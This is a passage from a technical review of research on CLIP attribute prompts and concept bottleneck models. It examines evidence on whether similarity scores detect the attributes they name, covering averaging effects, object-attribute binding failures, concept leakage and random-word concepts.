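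CLIP itself also limits the result. *Grounding Descriptions in Images informs Zero-Shot Visual Recognition* (2024) reports that a model trained to tie descriptions more closely to images beats CLIP by 6 to 7 per cent on average when the prompts contain only descriptions. If better training helps with the same kind of text, the lists are not the only cause of CLIP's weaker results.

When the class names are put back, good and bad lists score almost the same. GPT-3's attributes and the five chosen with images both score 59.5 per cent, though they differed by 8 points without the names. Anyone who judged these two lists by the standard test would conclude that they were equally good descriptions.

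### Keeping the name once

Ma and colleagues offer the most direct reply to the averaging explanation. They use the class name in exactly one prompt and leave it out of all the others, so there are no repeated versions of the name to average. Up to a constant, the score is

$$s(c,x) = w\,\phi(\text{name},x) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(d_j,x),$$

where the $d_j$ are descriptions without the name and $w$ sets how much the name counts.

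They also choose descriptions to separate classes that CLIP is likely to confuse. CLIP first uses the class names to shortlist candidates for the image, three in most of the tests. For each candidate, the method looks up how well every phrase in a pool matches labelled training images of that class. It keeps the five phrases that, on average, match that class better than the other candidates by the widest margin. For example, "sailing through the air" might separate an albatross from a penguin, whereas "is a seabird" fits both.

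The table gives their accuracy in per cent with ViT-B/32.

| Text beside the single name prompt | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Birds | Satellite | Places | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (plain CLIP) | 61.87 | 54.74 | 51.69 | 40.92 | 39.01 | 43.09 | 62.81 |
| The language model's own list for the class | 61.99 | 55.09 | 51.79 | 43.31 | 39.91 | 43.09 | 62.97 |
| Phrases assigned to classes at random | 61.88 | 54.86 | 52.00 | 41.46 | 38.98 | 43.24 | 62.81 |
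| Five selected from a "random" pool | 62.18 | 55.22 | 52.31 | 40.82 | 40.44 | 44.73 | 66.12 |
| Five selected from the language model's phrases | 62.57 | 55.48 | 53.80 | 49.89 | 42.64 | 47.23 | 66.37 |

Every row uses the best value of $w$ for that row. A very large $w$ reproduces plain CLIP, so even useless text can hardly score much below the baseline. Even with this advantage, the language model's own lists gave almost no improvement outside satellite images and places. This agrees with the earlier controls, in which most of the gain disappeared without averaging over names.

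The selected phrases did better everywhere, so Ma and colleagues conclude that classification does benefit from the meaning of descriptions if the descriptions are properly selected. I think the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Selection used labelled images, up to 732 per class on ImageNet, whereas the language model's lists were made without them. A phrase can separate two classes in those images for reasons unrelated to its meaning, much as classifiers trained on scores for random words can do well.

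The "random" pool helps to separate the effect of selection from the effect of meaning. If the pool consists of meaningless text, as its name suggests, selection alone produced nearly all of the gain on flowers and a little under half of it on ImageNet. Meaning then added the difference between the last two rows, which is 0.3 points on flowers, 0.4 on ImageNet, 1.5 on birds, and 2 to 3 on places and textures. The difference is 9 points on satellite images, but that dataset has no official training split, and the selection used 1,000 labelled images per class.

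The phrases the method picked add to the doubt. For one image, its list for the eastern towhee, a bird with a black or brown back, includes "greenish upperparts". The list for the texture "stained" includes "stretchy and flexible" and "Curved teardrop shapes". These phrases evidently helped to tell the candidates apart in CLIP's space, even though they are false descriptions of the class.

When Ma and colleagues set $w$ to zero, the selected phrases still reached 50.1 per cent on ImageNet, against 11.7 for a language model's lists and 0.1 for random assignment. The comparison favours the selected phrases, because they were used only to choose among three candidates that CLIP had already found by name. Using the names alone, CLIP ranked the right candidate first in 61.9 per cent of cases. So even the selected phrases were worse than the names at ordering the short list, although adding them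 to the names improved the result.

### Descriptions written to match CLIP

The methods so far begin with text meant to describe the class, written by a person or a language model. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, instead trained a language model to write whatever text best matches the images according to CLIP. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, 25 questions about each class, then used reinforcement learning to increase the average similarity between its description and images of the class. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model kept the text readable.

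They then had ChatGPT sort the descriptions. A description was "spurious" if it gave no information about the class, like "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the name. An informative description was "non-visual" if it added only information about something other than appearance, such as where a bird lives. In a sample, ChatGPT agreed with the researchers' judgement 86 per cent of the time for the spurious category and 88 per cent for the visual one.

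For CLIP on a dataset of flowers, 45 per cent of the descriptions were spurious, and 64 per cent of the informative ones were non-visual. Only about one description in five was therefore both informative and about the flower's appearance. The accuracy results are consistent with this.

| Descriptions used for flowers (CLIP) | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---:|
| 80 hand-written templates | 63.3 |
| Spurious only | 72.2 |
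| Informative, visual | 66.9 |
| Informative, non-visual | 73.5 |

The team repeated the experiment with seven models and six datasets. In 33 of the 42 combinations, the learned descriptions beat the hand-written templates. Spurious descriptions contributed substantially in 26 of those 33. Among the 19 cases where informative descriptions alone helped, non-visual descriptions mattered in 15.

Flowers were an extreme case for CLIP. For birds, 84 per cent of its descriptions were informative, and 64 per cent of those were visual. The visual descriptions gave higher accuracy than the non-visual ones, 53.4 per cent compared with 50.4 per cent. Results also differed for other models. SigLIP, a later model of the same type, often ended up with text that reads like a photo credit.

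The reward measures similarity to the right class only, so it also favours text that would raise the similarity of every class equally. Such text cannot affect a decision, so the reward doesn't support the conclusion that CLIP recognises flowers by their habitat. The descriptions also contain the class names, which makes prompt averaging a possible explanation again. Some of the "non-visual" information looks like a second name. For example, one of CLIP's descriptions of the grape hyacinth gives the Latin name *Muscari*, and a caption on the internet might well use either name.

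The narrower conclusion still weakens the case for using attribute lists as explanations. Text can help CLIP without describing anything visible, so when an attribute prompt helps, we can't assume that the visible property it names is the reason.

### From average accuracy to one prediction

All these controls compare average accuracy over thousands of images, which can neither confirm nor refute Menon and Vondrick's claim about single images, such as that CLIP labels a picture a tiger because of its stripes. GPT-3's attributes and random text had the same average accuracy with ViT-B/32 but changed different numbers of predictions, so there are presumably images that CLIP gets right with "stripes" and wrong with "jmhj", and the stripes may be the reason for some of them.

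Nonsense also raises accuracy on average, so a gain in accuracy is no longer enough to presume that the attributes are contributing, as one could argue before 2023. Gare and colleagues propose that anyone who claims interpretability for attribute prompts should also report accuracy without class names. That would be a good habit, and a result near chance would be enough to reject a list of attributes. A high result would be less conclusive, because an attribute that can identify a waffle by itself may still make no difference in a prompt where the word "waffle" is already enough.

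The nonsense test could be applied to a single image. In the invented example of the waffle and the pancake, "grid pattern" raised waffle's similarity by 0.025. To interpret that gain, one would need to measure how much random text in the same place raises the similarity for the same photograph. If "waffle, which has jmhj" also gains 0.025, the words "grid pattern" add nothing beyond the effect of random text. If random text adds only 0.005, the remaining 0.020 is due to the words "grid pattern", though it could still reflect how strongly CLIP associates them with waffles in general, whether or not this waffle has a visible grid.

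## Whether a similarity score detects the attribute it names

An explanation such as "yellow beak: 0.31" assumes that the score measures whether the bird has a yellow beak. That assumption can fail in three ways. The beak may be black. The beak may be yellow, but the score may come from something else, such as a yellow breast or a species that usually has a yellow beak. Or the words may name something that no photograph shows, as when a language model lists "spicy" for a curry.

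Comparing scores with human labels can show when a yellow beak is wrongly reported, but not when a score is right for the wrong reason. Detecting that requires a test that changes the input, such as erasing the beak from the image.

### Which attribute belongs to which object

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, gave models a photograph and two captions, one correct and one with the adjectives swapped. For a photograph of a crouched cat and an open door, for example, the wrong caption described an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose the correct caption in 62 per cent of 28,748 such cases, where guessing would give 50. Among other vision-language models, Flava scored 73 per cent, X-VLM 87 and BLIP 88.

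CLIP's result is close to what we would expect from a model that treated a caption as a "bag of words", ignoring how the words fit together. Many attributes in CUB, a standard set of bird photographs, pair a colour with a body part, so such a model would confuse a yellow beak and black wings with a black beak and yellow wings.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the weakness to training. When they shuffled the words of the captions in two standard image-search datasets, most models still matched captions to images almost as accurately. CLIP is trained on the same kind of matching task, and a batch seldom contains both "black jacket and blue sky" and "blue jacket and black sky", so recognising the words is usually enough. Adding near-miss captions like these to the training improved the results considerably.

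The information may still be in the image embedding. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) repeated the swapped-caption test on three sets of computer-generated scenes, and CLIP scored 50, 51 and 56 per cent. They also trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings alone to identify the colour of a particular object, such as the cube. On the scenes where CLIP had scored 56 per cent, these classifiers chose the right colour out of eight 96 per cent of the time, when tested on pairings of colour and object that were not in the training data.

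A linear classifier can partly succeed even without this information. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained image encoders to register which attributes were present but not which object had them, the same procedure reached 66 per cent. The gap between 66 and 96 per cent is therefore better evidence than the 96 alone that CLIP's image embedding records which object is which colour. But attribute prompts rely on the cosine between image and text, which makes almost no use of that information.

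### Purple lemons

An attribute's similarity score can also be high because an associated object is nearby. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) made 494 images by placing photographs of two fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background. They compared each image with sentences such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple", using five colours. CLIP chose the right colour 93 per cent of the time when the picture showed one object, but 1 per cent of the time when it showed two. With two objects, it chose the other object's colour 93 per cent of the time, such as purple for a lemon next to an eggplant.

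That is far worse than guessing, so a failure to link colours with objects can't be the whole explanation. Yamada and colleagues suggest that the word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture, while "purple" helps to account for the eggplant, which the sentence doesn't mention.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Let $l$, $y$, $e$ and $p$ be vectors of length 1 for lemon, yellow, eggplant and purple. Natural pairs overlap, so $l\cdot y=e\cdot p=a$ with $a>0$, and all other pairs are at right angles. Suppose the image vector is the sum $f=l+y+e+p$, and each text vector is the sum of its words, scaled to length 1. Then

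$$f\cdot\frac{l+y}{\lVert l+y\rVert}=\sqrt{2(1+a)},\qquad f\cdot\frac{l+p}{\lVert l+p\rVert}=\sqrt{2}\,(1+a).$$

"Purple lemon" scores higher than "yellow lemon" by a factor of $\sqrt{1+a}$, because "yellow" partly repeats "lemon". If the colours have no association with the objects, $a$ is zero and the two texts score the same. Without the eggplant, $f=l+y$ and "yellow lemon" scores much higher.

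The tie matches the result of another of the team's experiments, in which they generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon beside a green eggplant. CLIP chose the right colour 44 per cent of the time and the other object's colour 52 per cent.

The bias also appeared when the team asked about an object's parts instead of its colour, such as a tail for a cat or a wheel for a car. It occurred in everyday photographs as well as on white backgrounds. The team looked through 100 of CLIP's colour mistakes on a standard set of questions about such photographs and attributed roughly half to this bias. In one, CLIP labelled a banana near black-and-white portraits "black".

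### Whether newer models still do this

Model size made little difference to CLIP's accuracy with two objects, which stayed between 1 and 12 per cent across nine versions. Yamada and colleagues tested BLIP, its successor BLIP-2 and OFA, a model that answers by generating text, and found that the training method mattered more than size. BLIP and BLIP-2 can score an image and a text either by comparing separate embeddings, as CLIP does, or by processing the two together.

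| Model and scoring method | Right colour, two objects (per cent) | Other object's colour (per cent) | Right colour, one object (per cent) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP, separate embeddings | 1.1 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
| BLIP, separate embeddings | 8.6 | 87.9 | 84.6 |
| BLIP, processed together | 12.3 | 84.1 | 92.5 |
| BLIP-2, separate embeddings | 13.8 | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| BLIP-2, processed together | 33.0 | 62.7 | 92.5 |
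| OFA, generated text | 85.5 | 7.8 | 87.9 |

BLIP did well on the swapped captions but badly on this test. Both swapped captions name both objects, so neither leaves out an object that a stray colour word could stand for. A good result on one test therefore doesn't show that a model is free of the other problem.

These tests predate SigLIP 2 and other recent CLIP-style models, so the percentages may not hold for them. Training a newer model to match whole captions to whole images still does little to make it connect attributes with objects, unless the training includes near-miss captions. It is therefore worth running both tests on a newer model before using its attribute scores as explanations.

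### What 88 per cent accuracy is worth

Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared CLIP's scores directly with human labels in *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023). They used CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labelled for 312 attributes. They counted an attribute as present if its similarity to the photograph exceeded a threshold chosen on separate images. CLIP agreed with the labels 88.2 per cent of the time, averaged over the attributes.

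Most attributes are absent from most birds, however, so a program that always answers "absent" would also score well. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, supply the numbers for an estimate. For 278 of the attributes, they count 152,125 cases in which a test photograph has the attribute and the relevant body part is visible. With 5,794 test photographs, the share of attributes present is

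$$\frac{152{,}125}{5{,}794\times 278}\approx 0.094,$$

and always answering "absent" would be right about 90.6 per cent of the time.

This is an estimate, because the count excludes hidden body parts and the 34 attributes that describe the whole bird, such as its size. But the count would have to miss a fifth of all the attributes present for the "absent" strategy to drop to 88.2 per cent. CLIP was therefore probably no more accurate than a program that doesn't use the picture.

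At these rates, a typical bird has about 29 of the 312 attributes. A detector that always answers "absent" makes about 29 errors per bird, while one with 88.2 per cent accuracy makes about 37. A detector could reach 88.2 per cent by finding only half of the attributes present and reporting another 22 that aren't there, in which case most of the attributes it reported would be wrong.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are noisy but say that this has little effect on their method's interpretability. The 88 per cent figure can't support that claim. It also doesn't show that the scores are useless, since a useful score can give wrong answers if the threshold is poorly chosen.

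One measure avoids this problem: the chance that a photograph with an attribute scores higher than one without it, where guessing gives 50 per cent. On CUB, Yan and colleagues report 64 per cent for a classifier whose attribute scores imitate CLIP's similarities, with any attribute the classifier discarded counted as a guess. Their own model, trained on the human labels, reached only 78 per cent, so some of the difficulty probably lies in the photographs or the labels. CLIP's similarities seem to contain some information about the attributes, but too little to make a single score reliable.

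### Labels from other models

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) checked machine-made labels on three datasets: Shapes3d (computer-generated objects, 42 attributes), CelebA (celebrity faces, 39 attributes) and CUB (112 attributes used). It compared CLIP with Grounding DINO, which locates objects described in text, and a small version of LLaVA, which answers questions about images. Precision is the share of reported attributes that are correct, and recall is the share of attributes present that the model reports. The table gives macro averages, which weight categories equally however common they are.

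| Labeller | Shapes3d: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

For yes-or-no labels, a macro average usually gives "present" and "absent" equal weight, so guessing would score about 0.5. If that is how the team calculated it, CLIP's labels for birds were barely better than guesses. The other models labelled birds better, but Grounding DINO's precision fell from near-perfect on birds to 0.56 on faces, so a labeller that does well on one dataset still needs testing on the next.

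All three did badly on Shapes3d, even though its attributes are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect the models had seen few synthetic images of this kind. They also think larger models might produce better labels, at a higher cost.

Models with poor attribute scores could still classify well. The team trained concept bottleneck models, which compute scores for named concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone. On CUB, a model that learned its concepts from CLIP's similarities scored 0.68 for predicting the species, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model that learned from human labels scored 0.69, although its concepts matched those labels far better. Accurate class predictions are therefore weak evidence that the attributes in the explanation are right.

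### Whether the score depends on the right part of the image

If a score for "yellow beak" measures the beak, it should depend on the part of the picture that shows the beak. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with heatmaps that estimate how much each region of an image contributes to the image's similarity to a text. The estimates are based on how sensitive the similarity is to features in the image encoder's last attention layer.

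One test used 50 computer-generated scenes of simple objects to measure how closely the heatmap for a word such as "red" matched the outlines of the objects it described. The overlap, measured as a cosine, was 0.67 for colours, 0.60 for shapes, 0.58 for materials, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for positions such as "left". Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change the overlap. An explanation based on an object's colour is therefore more believable than one based on its size or position.

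The team also studied phrases in 60 everyday photographs. For a picture of horses, none of them white, the heatmap for "white" highlighted nothing, but the one for "white horse" highlighted the horses. In general, the heatmap for a phrase closely matched the sum of the heatmaps for its words, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more even when one of the words was wrong for the picture. Multiplying the heatmaps, which would keep only the places where both words apply, gave a much worse match.

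The similarity scores followed the same pattern. A wrong word by itself usually scored well below the noun, but the phrase containing both scored almost as high as the noun alone. "White horse" can therefore score high on an image of a brown horse, and presumably so can an attribute prompt such as "horse, which is white". Phrases with a correct word mostly scored higher than the noun alone. This supports measuring how much an attribute changes the score for the name, as in the waffle example, rather than the score itself.

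Zhao and colleagues caution that they used few images and that no heatmap is perfectly faithful. A heatmap can also peak on the beak even when the features there carry information from elsewhere in the image. A stronger test is to remove the beak from the image and see whether the similarity score drops.

Yan and colleagues tested whether a concept's score depends on the part it names, using concept bottleneck models built on CLIP's image encoder. They covered the named part with a plain colour, then covered areas of about the same size elsewhere on the same object. If the score depends on the named part, covering that part should lower the score more.

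The existing model CEM was good at recognising the parts of everyday objects. It scored 86.8 out of 100 on a measure of how well its concept scores rank images that show a part above those that don't. But covering the named part lowered that part's concept score more than covering other areas in only 51.3 per cent of cases, which is close to chance. CEM apparently got much of its evidence from the rest of the object. For example, lamps usually have shades, so recognising a lamp is nearly enough to predict that it has a shade.

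EA-CBM, the team's own model, learns from images in which people have marked where each attribute appears. Its training rewards scores that fall when the marked region disappears but not when another region does. On the same objects, covering the named part had the larger effect in 78.2 per cent of cases. On birds the figure was 96.1 per cent, compared with 67.7 for CEM. EA-CBM had an advantage because its training resembled the test, though the two covered regions in different ways.

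The team also trained a version without the marked regions. On birds, it recognised attributes slightly better than the full model, scoring 32.8 against 32.0. But its heatmaps peaked near the right body part in only 17.8 per cent of cases, compared with 98.4 per cent for the full model. The test counted a peak as correct if it fell within a window covering about 16 per cent of the picture, so random peaks would score roughly the same as this version. Two models can therefore match human labels about equally well even when their evidence seems to come from different parts of the picture.

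All these models had extra training on top of CLIP, so the results don't directly measure the cosines that attribute prompts use. But those cosines are unlikely to depend on the right region any more reliably, since CLIP's training never indicates which part of an image a word refers to.

### Attributes that a photograph cannot show

CLIP produces a similarity score for any text, including "spicy". A photograph of a curry may well score higher than one of ice cream, because captions of curries mention spice more often. The score could agree with the label, since the curry is spicy, and even help to classify the dish. But spiciness is not visible, so there is no region of the picture to cover as a test, and the score can only reflect what kind of dish it looks like.

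Asking a language model for visible properties can still produce non-visual ones. Chan and colleagues asked GPT-3 for "visual attributes" but acknowledge that it could still return others, which their method doesn't filter out. Debole and colleagues note that non-visual concepts also appear in widely used concept bottleneck models and affect their predictions.

CLIP seems to give such words less weight on average. For the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of image captions, Zhao and colleagues measured how important each word was to the match and compared this with people's ratings of how concrete the word is. Concreteness accounted for about a third of the variation in importance, which leaves plenty of room for exceptions. A food word that often appears in captions could easily be one.

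Someone can remove "spicy" from a list of attributes without running a model, but "large" is harder to judge. A wren photographed up close can fill as much of the frame as a distant eagle. Unless something else in the picture shows the scale, a high score for "large" must come from how the bird is framed or from the model recognising the species.

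## Classifiers trained on attribute scores

Menon and Vondrick's classifier gives all of a class's attributes equal weight, even though CLIP detects some attributes much better than others. A classifier trained on labelled images can instead learn the weights, so it can give unreliable scores less weight and use one attribute for several classes. Its prompts can also omit the class name without the collapse in accuracy seen with untrained lists. However, training rewards only correct classification, so the classifier can use any information about the class in a score, even if that information is unrelated to the named attribute.

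### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues introduced the name "concept bottleneck model" in 2020 for classifiers that predict only from the scores of named concepts. Experts chose the concepts, and people labeled each training image for every concept. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) write that the design is attractive because people can inspect a decision through the concepts that produced it and correct the decision by correcting those concepts.

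In the usual version, the second step is linear. If $s_k(x)$ is the score of concept $k$ for image $x$, the score of class $c$ is

$$z_c(x)=b_c+\sum_{k=1}^{K}W_{ck}\,s_k(x),$$

where $W_{ck}$ is a learned weight and $b_c$ a constant. Concept $k$ contributes $W_{ck}\,s_k(x)$, and the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the class score. Menon and Vondrick's average is the special case in which each class gives weight $1/n$ to its own $n$ prompts and zero to all others.

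A weight is how much the class score rises when one concept score rises by one unit and the others stay the same. But in real images, concept scores seldom change alone. The scores for "citrus fruit" and "orange colour", for example, tend to rise together, so training can divide the weight between them in many ways without changing the predictions much.

Labeling every concept by hand is expensive. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with a method called LaBo. GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each class, a smaller language model split them into short phrases, and a program deleted the class names. LaBo then kept 50 phrases per class, preferring phrases that matched images of only a few classes and that together covered varied content. Each concept's score is CLIP's similarity between the image and the phrase, so only the final weights need training.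 A softmax across the classes makes each phrase's weights positive and sum to 1.

LaBo averaged 63.4 per cent accuracy over eleven datasets with one labelled image per class, compared with 51.7 per cent for a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on the image embeddings. With all the training images, the linear probe reached 87.4 per cent and LaBo 85.7 per cent.

Yang and colleagues took the most heavily weighted phrases for a sample of classes and showed people the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for each phrase. On average, people thought the phrase applied to only 14.1 per cent of the images, partly because some datasets have low-resolution images. The top phrases for the Barbeton daisy include "named after the city of barberton", which a photograph cannot show, and a misspelling of the dandelion's scientific name.

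Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to networks other than CLIP in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked GPT-3 for each class's important features, its broader categories and the things commonly seen around it. They then removed phrases that were too long, too close to a class name or another phrase, or poorly matched to the training images. For each remaining concept, they trained a direction in the network's activations so that its scores on the training images rose and fell with CLIP's similarity scores for that concept. They dropped the concept if the two sets of scores disagreed too much on held-out images.

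For ImageNet, this left 4,505 concepts for a model built on ResNet-50, a standard network. The model's final layer is sparse, meaning most of its weights are zero, and each class uses only 25 to 35 concepts. The model reached 72.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.4 for ResNet-50 with an equally sparse final layer and 76.1 for the original network.

Label-Free CBM rescales each concept score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images. A score of zero means the concept is about as present as in a typical image, and a negative score can support a class that gives the concept a negative weight. In one explanation of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributes most, and "NOT a rosy breast" also adds to the score. These contributions are exact for the final layer, but the words came from GPT-3 and were tied to the network using labels from CLIP. CLIP's mistakes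 about an attribute can therefore carry over into the explanation of a different model.

### Leakage

Suppose a bird classifier has the concept "has wings". All birds have wings, so a correct yes-or-no answer can't distinguish species. But if the score is usually 0.21 for gulls and 0.23 for wrens, the final layer can use the difference to separate them. This is called leakage, where concept scores carry information about the class that isn't part of what the concept names mean.

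*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage by comparing each predicted concept $\hat c_k$ with its true value $c_k$:

$$\text{CTL}_k=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_k,y)-I(c_k,y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $y$ is the class, $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class, and $I$ is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. For "has wings", the true concept gives $I=0$, so any class information in the score counts as leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this from inter-concept leakage, in which a concept's score contains information about other concepts. For example, a "yellow beak" score might partly reflect a yellow breast.

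Saralajew and colleagues estimated how much of the accuracy on CUB the concepts could account for. They trained classifiers to predict the species from human labels for 112 attributes of each photograph. The best reached 37.5 per cent accuracy, whereas a concept bottleneck model trained in the standard way reached 72.6 per cent. The lower figure is not a strict ceiling, because a single online worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and yes-or-no labels omit the degrees of an attribute that a picture can show. Still, the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

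A model can learn to predict attributes that a photograph doesn't show, partly because of the standard training labels. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote over each species, so all photographs of a species have the same concept labels, even if the bird's legs are out of frame. These species-level labels agree with the labels of individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time, yet the model matched the species-level labels 94.8 per cent of the time. A model can do that by recognising the species and predicting its typical attributes.

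Saralajew and colleagues also varied how much of the image each concept score could use. A linear classifier trained on the scores identified the species 72 per cent of the time when each score could use the whole image, but 43 per cent when each score came from a single patch 33 pixels wide. The lower figure is close to what the human labels support. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 95.8 to 90.4 per cent. Most of the extra class information therefore seems to come from outside the patch, although the two setups also used different types of network.

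Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the difference between 0.21 and 0.23. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. But the pattern of yes and no answers remains, and 112 answers can easily identify one of 200 species. In the audit on CUB, rounding the standard model's scores reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on them only slightly, from 69.0 to 68.5 per cent. With labels for individual photographs, the drop was larger, from 57.2 to 52.1 per cent.

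*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds that Label-Free CBM "leaks strongly" because its final layer uses class information carried by the continuous scores. Not all leakage is undesirable, though. If the list omits a property needed to separate two species, the classifier may need some extra information to achieve good accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues accept this, but want researchers to find the source of the accuracy before attributing it to the named concepts.

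### Random words as concepts

If a final layer can use attribute scores whatever the attributes are called, it should also work when the names are nonsense. Yan, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) by replacing GPT-3's attributes with phrases of one to five random English words. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's similarity scores between images and these phrases. Unlike the random text in WaffleCLIP, the phrases were not paired with class names. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five of the eight datasets.

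| Dataset | 4 random phrases | 4 GPT-3 attributes | 512 random phrases | 512 GPT-3 attributes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Birds (CUB) | 2.42 | 12.98 | 64.79 | 67.64 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday classes) | 31.26 | 60.30 | 92.81 | 93.67 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday classes) | 10.17 | 16.13 | 77.40 | 77.55 |
| Cars | 5.06 | 13.41 | 75.09 | 75.13 |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78 | 8.81 | 75.12 | 75.75 |

With four phrases, GPT-3's attributes were far better than random phrases. With 512 phrases, or the whole attribute pool if it was smaller, the gap was at most 2.9 points on all eight datasets, and random phrases did slightly better on food. On birds, cutting the random list from 512 to 256 phrases lowered accuracy only slightly, but cutting it to 64 lowered accuracy sharply.

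A third set of phrases, which combined random colours with "wings", as in "red wings" or "yellow wings", helps to explain the pattern. These phrases are at least about birds, and they beat the random words in short lists but did worse in long ones. The wing phrases all have similar embeddings, so each additional one adds little information, whereas the embeddings of random words point in many different directions.

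### Why the names need not matter

The arithmetic is visible in two dimensions. Suppose a network represents an image by the activation $a=(2,1)$, and the concept layer projects it on the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The scores are

$$s_1=2+1=3,\qquad s_2=2-1=1.$$

Call the first score "red" and the second "striped". A linear layer can recover the activation exactly:

$$a_1=\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}=2,\qquad a_2=\frac{s_1-s_2}{2}=1.$$

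Suppose the original classifier scored "strawberry" as $3a_1-a_2=5$. The concept model can reproduce this score for every image with the formula $s_1+2s_2$, which here gives $3+2=5$. The explanation would read "red contributed 3, striped contributed 2". Swapping the two names would change it to "striped contributed 3, red contributed 2", but the prediction and accuracy would stay the same because the calculation doesn't use the names.

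With only the "red" score, the layer could not do this, because the activations $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ both give a score of 3. Short lists behave differently because they lose information when they have fewer scores than there are dimensions that matter. The choice of directions then determines which information remains.

The same algebra works in higher dimensions. Let $P$ be the matrix whose rows are the concept directions, so the scores are $s=Pa$, and let $V$ be the weights of any linear classifier on the activations. If $P$ loses no information, the concept model can use the weights $W=VP^{+}$, where $P^{+}$ is a matrix that undoes $P$. Then $Ws=VP^{+}Pa=Va$. Yan, Wang and colleagues used a version of CLIP with 512-dimensional embeddings, so 512 phrases with linearly independent embeddings are enough to recover the classifier exactly. They suggest that random words work because the words'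 embeddings are nearly at right angles, but linear independence is sufficient.

LaBo uses 10,000 phrases for birds. Its restriction to positive weights doesn't prevent this kind of recovery, because adding the same amount to every class's weight for a phrase doesn't change how the classes rank.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "linearity problem", because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the researchers obtained more than 85 per cent accuracy with nonsense concepts such as "hboxpfschan", and also with terms from Roman law. They propose adding a non-linear step inside the part of the model that computes the concept scores, which they say makes accuracy depend on the concept set. This can't be guaranteed in general, because they train that part to imitate the similarities from CLIP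 or a comparable model. If it did so perfectly, the final layer would again receive linear projections of an embedding.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) give a more general result in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. A "post-hoc" model adds concepts to an already trained network. The network's activations may have $d$ coordinates but vary in only $m$ independent directions, with $m$ much smaller than $d$. If they lie in a flat $m$-dimensional space, $m$ random projections almost always suffice to recover them exactly, even if the model passes each score through a reversible function. If they lie on a curved surface, recovery requires more projections, but the number grows in proportion to $m$ and only logarithmically with $d$. This may be why 256 random phrases did almost as well as 512 on the birds.

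The result shows what a final layer could do but doesn't prove that any particular one does it. Experiments suggest that it happens in practice. When Schmalwasser and colleagues added random directions on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose towards the original network's and the error in reconstructing the activations fell. Concept models built from a labelled image collection, a database of common knowledge or a language model did only slightly better than the same number of random directions.

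### Two sources of wrong concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues also examine the concept scores separately from class accuracy. They call the scores faithful if they predict the true concepts in the task's images as well as possible. This is narrower than the usual meaning of faithfulness, because the final layer can still misuse a correct score.

One source of error is a shift between datasets. A team may train a "striped" score on labelled fabrics and then apply it to birds, but striped fabric and striped feathers can produce different activations. The other source is systematic error in labels from vision-language models. If a model marks "boat" in every picture that contains water, the "boat" score will respond to water.

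The team measured the damage on Elements, a computer-generated dataset with known concepts. Each task image contains one object with a shape, a colour and a texture. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Trained layer" is a final layer trained in the usual way, and "correct rule" is one that combines the concepts according to the true class definitions.

| Images and labels used to learn the concepts | Concepts | Classes, trained layer | Classes, correct rule |
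|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task images, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, 25 per cent random label errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
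| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

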